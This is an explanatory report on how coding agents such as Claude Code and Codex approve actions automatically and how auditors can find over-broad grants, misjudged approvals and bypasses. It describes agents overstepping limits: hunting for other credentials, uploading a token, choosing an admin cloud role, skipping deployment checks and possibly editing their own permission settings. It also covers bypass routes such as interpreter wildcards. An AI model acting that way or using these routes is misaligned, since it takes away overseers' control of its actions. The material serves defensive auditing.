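# Auditing the actions an AI agent approves automatically, and how approval is bypassed

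## What it means for an agent to act without asking

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that read files, run commands, search the web or send messages. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next, until the task is done or something stops it. Coding agents such as Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, work this way on a developer's computer, and a single task can involve dozens of actions. The software asks a person for permission before some of these actions and runs the rest without asking. An audit of automatic approvals is meant to establish which actions run without asking, what allowed them, and whether that decision was appropriate for what the action did.

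### From the model's request to its effect

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of what text the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Permission checks are this kind of control.

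Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. After reading some files, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the shell) and its arguments (here `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests). Before running the command, the harness puts the request through a series of checks. According to Anthropic, it first runs hooks, which are handlers that the user has set up to run at fixed points and that can refuse a call outright. It then compares the call with the rules that forbid actions, and then with the rules that require asking the user. Each step can settle the call or pass it on. If the user has to decide, the harness displays an approval prompt that shows the command and asks whether to proceed. Once the call has permission, the harness starts a process that reads and writes whatever the project's test scripts specify, and the output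 goes back to the model for use in its next request.

The stages differ between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts three permission layers in Claude Code: hooks, a model that classifies risk, and a dialog with the user. It counts four in Codex: command rules, hooks, a model reviewer, and finally limits that the operating system enforces.

Many tools act on systems beyond the developer's machine. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and it may connect the agent to a chat service, an issue tracker or a database. When the harness passes a call to the server, the call can send a message to someone's inbox or change a production table. The July 2026 specification text of the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but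 it does not prescribe how to involve the user. Whether anyone is told about a message before it is sent therefore depends on the harness and its settings.

### The decision function

All of this checking amounts to a function with two inputs and three possible results:

d(action, context) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

The action is the tool call as the harness receives it. The context is everything else that can change the answer, such as the rules in the settings files, the session's permission mode, the folder the agent is working in and whether a sandbox is on. For the rules in Claude Code, Anthropic documents a fixed order of evaluation, which gives d roughly this form:

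1. If any deny rule matches the call, the result is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any ask rule matches, the result is ask.
3. Otherwise, if an allow rule matches, the result is allow.
4. Otherwise the permission mode and the built-in defaults decide.

A rule gains no priority by being more specific. If one rule denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool and another allows the harmless command that lists stored files, the listing command still fails. Context matters most at the last step, when no rule mentions the command. Such a shell command prompts the user for approval in Manual mode (unless it is on a built-in list of read-only commands), is refused in dontAsk mode, and runs immediately in bypassPermissions mode.

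Written instructions to the model are not part of d. A developer who puts "never touch production" in the project's instruction file changes what the model is likely to request, but not what the harness allows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes the same criticism of natural-language policies in general, which nothing enforces except the compliance of the model they are supposed to restrain.

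When the result is "ask", a person or a model reviewer must answer. A model reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks tool calls in a person's place. An action is automatically approved if it is allowed without a person deciding at that moment, whether a rule, a mode, a default or a model reviewer let it through. A command that a person has just approved at a prompt is not automatic. But if that person chose not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for that kind of shell command and automatically approves matching commands in later sessions in the same repository.

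Automatically approved actions can make up nearly everything an agent does. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to a model reviewer, which approved 713, for a total of 9,993 automatic approvals. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor also start with a model reviewer, in an "auto mode" where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

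### When to ask, and what can be reached

An approval rule determines when the harness must stop for a decision. A sandbox uses the operating system or a container to limit which files a running process can open and which networks it can contact. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the distinction as what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* page describes separate Codex settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask. The sandbox mode can be `read-only`, `workspace-write` (edits and routine commands inside the project folder) or `danger-full-access`. The approval policy can be `untrusted`, which asks before any command outside a trusted set, `on-request`, which asks when Codex needs to leave the sandbox, or `never`. Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask for approval in either of the last two sandbox modes, but `workspace-write` still stops its commands from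 writing outside permitted folders, while `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's limits.

The two controls also act at different moments. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code explains that the harness evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox regardless of what the command does. The sandbox can therefore stop actions that a permission rule misses, because the rule is checked only against a description of the action. A rule against reading a secrets file stops Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`. Anthropic warns that it does not stop a script that opens the file itself, but the sandbox can block the script's access.

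The sandbox's coverage is narrower, however. In Claude Code, it applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the built-in tool for reading files or to what a remote MCP server does after receiving a call. It also treats wanted and unwanted deletions inside the project folder alike. Many products therefore combine approval with limits on the agent's scope. Of the 21 production agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 15 used approval at runtime and 16 let users configure the agent's scope, so at least ten had both.

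Turning on a sandbox can also change d. Anthropic describes an auto-allow mode in which Claude Code runs sandboxed shell commands without a prompt, and only commands that cannot run in the sandbox go through the ordinary permission flow. This increases the number of automatic approvals, but the sandbox limits what each approved command can affect. An auditor who counts prompts or automatic approvals without examining the sandbox's limits will misread this configuration.

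### Why an agent proposes a dangerous action

Permission checks matter because agents sometimes propose actions their users don't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post on its model reviewer, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The post discusses overeager help first and gives it most of the practical detail. The agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for, whether or not a grant covers it. Overeager help is hard to catch because it looks like competent problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning.

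An agent may also misjudge how far an action's consequences extend, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. The third reason is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. The last is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. This is the company's statement about its own models, made when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

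Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, and a deny rule works equally well against a confused agent and a hijacked one. Why the agent acted matters more when an auditor designs tests. Testing with hostile web pages will reveal little about an agent that oversteps while trying to help. A test for that needs an ordinary task with an obstacle, such as an expired credential, and a tempting shortcut around it.

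### Three ways a harmful action gets through

An over-broad grant is a rule, mode or default that, as written, permits actions its owner did not mean to permit. Developers often use an environment runner, a program that starts other commands inside a prepared environment. Someone who wants tests to run without a prompt may allow the runner followed by a wildcard. The runner executes whatever command follows its name, so, as Anthropic points out, the rule also permits a command that deletes files. A rule that names both the runner and the inner command avoids this. Sandbox boundaries can also be too wide. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox configuration that gave a development task write access to production.

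In a misjudged approval, the reviewer sees the harmful action correctly but still allows it. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. In misses like this, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's phrase as consent. People misjudge actions too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command shown to them.

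An approval bypass is an action that runs without the decision the policy requires for its actual effect. Claude Code had a flaw that allowed this before version 2.1.268. If a user wrote a deny or ask rule for a folder using a symbolic link (a second name that points to the folder), the rule did not apply when a call used the folder's real path. Anthropic states that, since that version, such a rule also applies to the real path on macOS and Linux.

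These failures leave different traces, so one kind of check will not find them all. When a grant is too broad, the harness follows its settings correctly, so the log shows only valid approvals, and the worst action the grant permits may not have happened yet. An auditor has to read each grant and work out what else it matches. Reading the settings will not reveal a misjudged approval, because the harness correctly sent the action for review. The auditor needs a record of what the reviewer saw and answered, or a trial with actions already known to be dangerous, which measures the share of them that the reviewer allows (the miss rate). A bypass can leave both the settings and the approval records looking sound. To find one, the auditor must compare decisions with effects observed on the machine or the service, or try several routes to the same protected effect and check whether d returns the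 same result for each.

Whether a case is an over-broad grant or a bypass sometimes depends on what counts as the policy. Claude Code matches shell rules against the text of a command, and Anthropic cautions that a deny rule on a program's usual form "isn't a security boundary around the program". A command in another form can do the same thing without matching the rule. That command is a bypass if the policy is that no code leaves the machine without a person's agreement, but it violates nothing if the policy is only the text of the rule. An audit therefore needs its policy stated in terms of effects before anyone reviews the settings.

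### What the finished code leaves out

Developers already check agents' work by reviewing the code. They usually look at a diff, a line-by-line list of what changed in the files. A diff doesn't show which other files the agent read, which commands it ran, or what it sent over the network. If two agents make the same correct repair, their diffs are identical, even if one of them also opened a file of credentials and posted a debugging script to a public code-sharing site.

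*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about deleted data and exposed secrets, and its survey of 203 developers suggests that those who review code carefully are not necessarily as careful about actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, a share not significantly different from that of other developers. These percentages are rough, because the sample was not representative and the developers reported their own behavior. The result is still plausible, since a developer can review a diff closely without seeing the commands the agent ran.

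Some automatic approvals are justified because the action can be reviewed afterwards. In auto mode, Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, and one reason Anthropic gives is that version control makes them reviewable. That reason does not apply to file reads or network requests, which version control does not record. Claude Code can also rewind files to an earlier checkpoint, but Anthropic notes that this does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the conversation. Rewinding also cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

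The evidence has to come from records of the actions themselves. OpenAI says it keeps agent-specific logs of Codex for this purpose, and Claude Code stores a transcript of each session by default. Few developers seem to use such records. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 of the 203 respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Even a complete transcript can miss actions, because it contains only the commands and their output. A script run by a command may open files or contact servers without printing anything.

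## Where automatic approvals come from, including those an agent obtains for itself

Codex can export a log event for each tool decision, which records whether the decision came from configuration or from the user, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Configuration can mean a default the vendor chose, a file a colleague committed, or a rule the user saved with one keypress months ago. To correct a grant of approval, an auditor needs to know who created it, how long it lasts and where the product stores it.

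### Grants that come with the product

Some commands run without a prompt on a fresh installation because the vendor has classed them as harmless. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only shell commands, which includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and read-only forms of `git`. Anthropic states that these run without a prompt in every permission mode. No setting can shorten the list, which stays the same until an update changes it. A user who wants a prompt for one of these commands has to add an ask or deny rule for it.

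Whether a command only reads depends on its arguments, so the list has exceptions. `find` can delete files, and in Manual mode Claude Code prompts if a wildcard in the command could expand into the deletion option. It also prompts when a command changes to another folder and runs `git` there, because git can execute that folder's hooks. `ps`, which lists running processes, prompts if its arguments could make it print environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. Versions before 2.1.290 don't check for one way of writing those arguments. Claude Code can therefore approve different commands on two machines with identical settings files, so an audit needs to record the version on each.

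Both products can also let the agent edit files in the project folder without asking. In Claude Code, the user turns this on with `acceptEdits` mode, and auto mode includes it. The permission lasts for the session unless a settings file makes the mode a default. According to Anthropic, `acceptEdits` also approves shell commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `sed` for paths inside the working folder. Codex recommends allowing editing without approval in folders under version control and read-only access in other folders. Its workspace also includes temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and the `/status` command shows which folders it includes.

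Both products exclude some files in the folder from free editing. Claude Code's protected paths include `.git`, its own `.claude` folder, shell startup files and the configuration of several package managers. Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only. Many of these files contain commands that another program will run later, so permission to edit them freely would amount to permission to run code. Ordinary project files can contain such commands too. If a user allows free edits and also allows `npm test`, the agent can run test code that it has just written, which is one reason to examine grants together.

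The vendor also chooses the mode a session starts in, and an update can change it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended that default to the other plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Everyone else, without writing a rule, went from answering prompts to relying on a model to review actions.

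### Rules the user writes

Users write most of their lasting rules into settings files. In Claude Code, a rule in `~/.claude/settings.json` applies to all the user's projects, and one in a project's `.claude/settings.local.json` applies to that project. Both stay in force until someone deletes them. A rule passed as a command-line option covers a single session. Users can also register a hook that returns "allow" for calls it recognizes. The hook skips the prompt, but an auditor who reads only the list of rules won't see the grant, because it is in the hook's code.

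How much a rule allows depends on where its wildcard is. `Bash(git log *)` allows one git subcommand, and `Bash(git *)` allows all of them. In `Bash(git * main)`, the wildcard also covers any options before `main`, including one that makes git run a program named in the command. Claude Code now warns about this rule at startup. An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included it in a sample configuration, so even careful users may have copied it into their settings.

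Codex keeps command rules in `.rules` files. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that each rule gives the opening words of a command and a decision: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. The default is `allow`, which does more than an ordinary approval rule because Codex runs the command outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule can have a similar effect because, by default, the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and the rule can approve the retry. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode disables these retries.

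The Codex rule format helps with review by letting an author list commands that a rule should match and commands that it should not. Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. A separate command reports the decision the rules give for any command the auditor supplies.

### Why an interpreter rule permits any code

A script interpreter, such as `python` or `node`, is a program that runs other programs written as text. Suppose a user tires of approving short Python scripts and adds the rule `Bash(python *)`. In Manual mode, the harness still prompts the user if the agent tries to delete a folder of data with the shell's own deletion command. But the agent could write a Python script that deletes the folder and ask to run that instead. The harness would run it without prompting because the command begins with `python`, and the rule check doesn't examine the script's contents.

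Python can delete files, open network connections and start any other program that the user could start. A rule that automatically approves Python commands therefore lets the agent do anything it could do with unrestricted shell access. A deny rule for the deletion command doesn't change this, because that command never appears in the text the harness checks.

Package managers create the same problem. A rule that allows `npm run` with any script name approves whatever the project's configuration file lists under that name, and the agent can often edit that file. Anthropic classifies blanket shell access, interpreter wildcards and package-manager run commands as rules known to grant arbitrary code execution. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. In Codex, an `allow` rule with only `python` as its pattern would permit even more, because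 the code would also run outside the sandbox.

Naming one particular script makes the rule narrower only if the agent can't edit that script without asking. Claude Code is stricter with some other programs that start commands. For example, a wildcard rule for `watch`, which reruns a command at intervals, does not approve anything that `watch` runs. Claude Code doesn't restrict interpreters this way in Manual mode, so a wildcard rule for an interpreter approves any command that matches it.

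### Approvals saved from a prompt

When Claude Code asks for approval to run `npm test`, the user can allow it and choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`. The saved rule is broader than the original command because the wildcard accepts any further arguments. Anthropic limits the risk by offering this option only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. If the user chooses the same option for a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules from one keypress.

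How long an approval lasts depends on the tool. Claude Code stores its saved rules for shell commands and web domains in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the repository, and they last into later sessions. Permission to edit files ends with the session. Codex writes an allowed command to `~/.codex/rules/default.rules` in the user's own configuration, so a command approved during work on a throwaway prototype can run without a prompt in a production repository the following month.

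A user's answer to one prompt can also approve later actions. From version 2.1.247, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command can offer to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode. Approving a written plan also changes the session's mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option on the plan prompt turns off further prompts for the session. A user who chooses that option only because the plan seems sensible also approves the commands that carry it out, before seeing them.

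Users can also grant automatic approval by accident. Claude Code lets users attach a comment when they answer a permission prompt. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab in the comment field of a file prompt selected the option to allow that action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. A user typing a reservation about one file edit could therefore have approved every similar edit that followed.

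### Settings from a repository or an organization

Anyone who can commit to a repository can propose automatic approvals for everyone who opens it. Claude Code reads allow rules from the project's `.claude/settings.json` but applies them only after the user accepts a dialog that lists the rules and asks whether to trust the folder. Deny and ask rules apply without this consent because they only add restrictions. Codex similarly loads rules from a project's `.codex/rules/` folder only when the user trusts the project's configuration.

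In Claude Code, the user's consent normally covers the whole repository, except for repositories nested inside it, and lasts into later sessions. Consent is tied to a location rather than to a particular version of the settings file, so an auditor should compare the current rules with those in the commit that the user accepted. The auditor should also check the personal file `.claude/settings.local.json`. Claude Code usually applies this file without asking for trust, but treats it as part of the repository if git tracks it.

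The repository can also influence the starting mode. Claude Code ignores a project setting that selects auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't use that setting to start a session without prompts. Other modes take effect from project settings in terminal sessions, so a team can commit a file that starts its members in `acceptEdits`, where edits and common file commands run without prompts.

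Organizations distribute grants through managed settings, which administrators deploy and users can't override, except for a few security-sensitive keys. These settings last until an administrator changes them. One option makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other settings source. Others make auto mode or bypass mode unavailable. In Codex, administrators can add restrictive command rules in `requirements.toml`, and Codex also loads rules from a team's shared configuration.

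Central control makes a grant easier to find, but a mistake in it affects many people at once. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A trusted domain added to such a configuration deserves the same kind of review as a shared firewall rule.

### Modes without prompts, and runs without a person

Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly everything. The user has to enable it when starting the program, with a flag for one session or a default in their settings for every session. On first use in an interactive session, the user sees a warning and a prompt to accept responsibility. Claude Code records the acceptance as `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` in `~/.claude/settings.json` and skips the warning afterwards. That line is evidence that someone has enabled the mode on the machine, but it doesn't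 show how often.

In this mode, deny rules still block actions, ask rules still prompt, and Claude Code still prompts when it detects a command that would delete the home folder or another critical location. From version 2.1.311, an environment variable can remove the prompt for those deletions. Claude Code reads the variable only from the environment in which it starts, so reviewing settings files will not show whether it is set.

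The on-screen label can also mislead in plan mode, which normally stops the agent from editing until the user has approved a plan. In an interactive terminal session with bypass permissions available, however, Claude Code still instructs the model to plan without editing but runs any edit the model attempts.

Codex calls its equivalent "full access", which OpenAI defines as `danger-full-access` combined with `never`. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese-language edition of its permissions page, describes a menu of three modes, in which the user, a model reviewer or nobody decides on requests to go beyond the workspace. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the reviewer and full-access modes appear in this menu only after the user enables them in the settings. Enabling a mode doesn't select it, so an auditor can't tell from the settings alone what the agent was allowed to do in a given chat.

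Unattended runs need a rule for handling approval requests, because nobody is present to answer them. From version 2.1.302, `claude -p`, the command for running Claude Code without an interactive session, starts in Manual mode by default and refuses any call that would need approval. Earlier versions could start such runs in auto mode if they hadn't fetched configuration from Anthropic's servers, as happened with some cloud providers. An update could therefore change how a scheduled job behaved even though nobody had edited the job.

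Claude Code doesn't show the trust dialog in `claude -p` runs. It skips a project's allow rules if nobody has trusted the folder, but a repository can also contain hooks, helper commands and MCP servers. Anthropic advises users to decide what an unfamiliar repository may run on their machine before they start `claude -p` there, and provides options that exclude the repository's settings.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a configuration for automated builds that combines `workspace-write` with `never`. Vaughan also reports that Codex 0.149.0, released on August 20, 2026, retired the `untrusted` policy, which prompted for commands that changed anything even when the sandbox already confined them. The report comes from a personal blog, and OpenAI's own page still listed the policy in June. Teams that relied on `untrusted` should check how their installed version handles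 it.

Anthropic warns that the list of allowed tools in its Agent SDK, a library for running the same agent from other software, only approves tools in advance. If a developer lists only `Read` and selects bypass mode, expecting a read-only agent, bypass mode still approves all the other tools, including the shell. To remove a tool, the developer has to put it on the separate list of disallowed tools.

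### Access to connected services

To call a chat service or code host, an agent needs a rule or mode in its harness that allows the call and a credential that authorizes the request to the service. Users and administrators create both, but only the rule appears in the agent's settings. Deleting the rule stops the automatic calls but leaves the credential valid for anything else that can use it.

In Claude Code, a rule can name one tool on an MCP server, a group of its tools, or all of them. For example, `mcp__github__get_*` covers the tools on a server named `github` whose names start with `get_`. A rule for the whole server also covers any tool the server's operator adds later. For connectors managed through Claude's website, an organization can set a tool to "ask". If that setting reaches the session, Claude Code asks for approval on every call, even in auto and bypass modes.

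Codex relies partly on labels that the tools supply. It always requires approval to call a tool whose description marks it as destructive, even if the description also marks it as read-only. This rule can't protect users from a destructive tool that lacks the label, so an auditor should test what the tools of an important connection do.

### Claude Code and Codex compared

The table follows Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code up to version 2.1.311 and OpenAI's for Codex as of mid-2026.

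| Source of the grant | Who creates it | Claude Code: storage and duration | Codex: storage and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands classed as safe | Vendor | List inside the program, until an update changes it | Routine commands run inside the sandbox under the default mode |
| Free edits in the project | User, or vendor through a default mode | `acceptEdits` or auto mode, for a session or as a saved default | `workspace-write`, for a session or saved in `config.toml` |
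| Written rules | User | Settings files, until someone deletes the rule | `.rules` files, until someone deletes the rule |
| "Don't ask again" | User, at a prompt | Shell and web rules stay in the repository's local settings; edit approval ends with the session | `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, for later runs |
| Repository settings | Anyone who can commit | `.claude/settings.json`, once the user trusts the folder | `.codex/rules/`, once the user trusts the project layer |
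| Organization settings | Administrator | Managed settings, until an administrator changes them | Team configuration, with restrictions in `requirements.toml` |
| No prompts | User, at launch or in settings | `bypassPermissions`, for a session or as a user default | `danger-full-access` with `never`, for a session or as a saved default |
| Unattended runs | Vendor default, or author of the job | Manual mode from 2.1.302, which refuses unapproved calls | `codex exec` with the sandbox and approval settings of the job |
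| Connected services | User or administrator | Rules by server or tool name; an organization can require a prompt | Approval always required for tools labelled destructive |

In practice, Claude Code and Codex differ most in how they handle saved approvals. Claude Code limits a saved approval for a shell command to one repository, whereas Codex stores it in a file that applies across the user's work and lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex is more restrictive with ordinary commands, because its default configuration uses the operating system to confine them, while Claude Code does so only if someone has turned on its sandbox.

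### What users had granted by June 2026

When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, it reported that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, which it considers essentially equivalent.

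It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% had granted permission for any code, which would be nearly everyone who had written a rule. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, the figure would be 48% of 49.5%, or about 24% of active users. In either case, at least roughly one active user in four had a rule under which Manual mode could no longer stop arbitrary code.

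Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure would count someone who saved a rule for a single test command along with someone who turned off almost every check. It is easier to interpret the finding that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these sessions may have run inside containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the company doesn't say how many.

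The figures come from a vendor arguing for its model reviewer, and they predate the change of default in August. They still matter for an audit because auto mode doesn't change settings files, so the old interpreter rules apply again when a user switches back to Manual mode.

### Rules an agent proposes and settings it edits

An agent can also obtain new approvals while it works. OpenAI points out that the main agent in Codex is optimized to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Anthropic describes several such cases from its internal use of Claude Code. The company selected these cases and doesn't say how many sessions they came from, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often agents do this.

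The most orderly way for an agent to obtain automatic approval is to ask the user for it. When Codex asks to run a command outside the sandbox, it may also propose a reusable rule that allows similar commands. Codex chooses the opening words that the rule will match. A shorter prefix means fewer interruptions later, but it also allows more commands that the user has never seen. If the user accepts, the rule is a valid grant approved by a human, even though the agent drafted its terms.

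OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully. Codex applies the strictest decision when several rules match, so if an administrator requires a prompt for publishing commands in `requirements.toml`, accepting a suggestion to allow those commands will not remove the prompt. Codex's `granular` approval policy can also automatically refuse whole categories of request, including the agent's requests for more permissions.

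An agent that can write files might instead edit the settings that restrict it, so Claude Code protects its `.claude` folder, its MCP configuration and its stored copy of the organization's settings. An allow rule that covers the folder doesn't remove this protection. Manual mode prompts for the write, while auto mode sends it to the model reviewer, whose default rules treat changes to the agent's own permission configuration as a reason to block. In bypass mode the write goes through, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* notes.

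The prompt for such a write can offer to let Claude edit files in its `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. A user who accepts this to save some notes also lets Claude edit the settings stored there. Anthropic provides a stricter option, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes the file-editing tools refuse writes to settings files in every mode. Codex protects its project configuration through the sandbox, so the limit also applies to scripts that the agent runs inside it, but full access removes this protection.

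An agent could also weaken the controls without editing a settings file, by starting a second agent with approvals turned off or by sending keystrokes to the terminal where its own approval prompts appear. Claude Code's model reviewer blocks both by default. In a related case from Anthropic's incident log, this one outside the harness, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped verification. The reviewer's rules also block this, because the deployment could affect infrastructure that other people use.

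### Credentials and cloud roles

A credential can give an agent permissions that are not listed in its settings. The harness decides whether to send a request, but the service that receives it will accept a valid token for anything the token's owner may do. The agent that began searching for other tokens after an authentication error would have gained the permissions of a different task or person if it had succeeded. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, where it could remain after the session ended.

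An agent can often find a credential more easily than it can use it unnoticed. Claude Code's file-reading and search tools run without review inside the project folder, so the agent may come across a token during ordinary work. In auto mode, the model reviewer blocks scans of credential stores for usable tokens, but it allows the agent to read a project's `.env` file and send each credential to the service it belongs to. Since version 2.1.257, it has also blocked requests for the credentials of the cloud machine the agent runs on, unless the organization has described a setup that allows them.

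OpenAI's reviewer is meant to block probing for credentials, tokens and cookies, but it examines only requests that already need approval, not routine actions inside the sandbox. If the sandbox permits a search for a token, the search runs without review. The protection comes later, when the agent tries to use the token over the network, which is off by default.

It is safer to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes configured secrets available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. On a developer's own machine, a sandbox can keep shell commands out of credential folders. Claude Code's `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting blocks its file tools from paths outside the working folders, even in bypass mode.

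Agents may also create permissions that are broader than the task needs. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to provision read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The model reviewer compared the request with the role and blocked the action. This was a privilege escalation even if the role was meant for someone else, because whoever held it could have changed far more than billing.

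A cloud role can also outlast every grant inside the harness. The cloud provider stores the role, so deleting a rule or ending a session doesn't remove it. In auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer blocks grants of cloud or repository permissions by default. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval unless an interpreter rule covers the command. Limiting the agent's own cloud credential is more dependable than either safeguard, because the provider refuses the request if that credential can't assign roles, even when the harness allows the command.

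### Work passed to a subagent

A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a task. The main agent's instructions to it appear where the user's message would normally be. A reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation may therefore mistake the main agent's own idea for something the user requested.

In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local ones. If the agent had told a subagent to delete those remote branches by name, the subagent's conversation would have contained an exact and apparently authorized order, but not the user's vague request.

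Claude Code's auto mode checks delegation to a subagent at three points. Before the subagent starts, the reviewer examines the delegated task while the user's original words are still available, and can refuse the delegation. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's own configuration. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and its report in case hostile content redirected it. This last check can only attach a warning. It can't undo what the subagent has done, and the main agent still receives the report.

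Claude Code checks for borrowed authority when the main agent delegates a task, but only if the reviewer is active. In other modes, a deny rule can prevent the main agent from starting a particular kind of subagent. The audit record of a subagent's action has to include both the user's original request and the instruction the subagent received. Otherwise the auditor, like a reviewer that sees only the subagent's conversation, can't compare the instruction with what the user asked for.

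## How people answer approval prompts

People nearly always say yes when a harness asks them to approve an action. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. An auditor who finds that a dangerous action triggers a prompt still needs to know how much protection the prompt gives.

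### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The approval rate mixes two things that an auditor wants to keep apart: how often people approve harmless actions, and how often they approve dangerous ones. Let *p* be the share of prompts that propose something dangerous, *s* the share of harmless actions that the user approves, and *m* the user's miss rate. Then

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × *s* + *p* × *m*

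When dangerous prompts are rare, the overall approval rate hardly depends on what share of them the user approves. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that the user approves 97% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 96.9% if the user refuses every dangerous action and 97.0% if the user approves them all. If 3% of prompts did deserve refusal, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve exactly 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

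The approval rate also depends on which prompts people still see. Someone who has saved rules for routine commands answers only the remaining prompts, and someone in bypass mode answers almost none. A user's approval rate can therefore change with their settings, even if they read prompts just as carefully as before.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for approval: they reject 39% of plans. But a plan describes an approach in plain language, which gives users more to disagree with than a command that runs the tests, and they may reject it simply to have it revised. The contrast shows that people can engage with a dialog, but it doesn't establish how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

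### One dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring a miss rate requires prompts whose right answer is known beforehand. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

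Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, a miss rate of about 86%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. These were misjudged approvals in the strict sense, since the prompt showed the danger openly. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also refused less often later in a session, rejecting about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different testers rather than following the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

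The 13.6% may not apply to real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have guessed that nothing bad could happen. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the alternative, a model reviewer, and published the result in the post that announced it as the default. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous command after a run of harmless ones, but much weaker evidence of how often developers do so on a repository they care about.

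### What developers report about themselves

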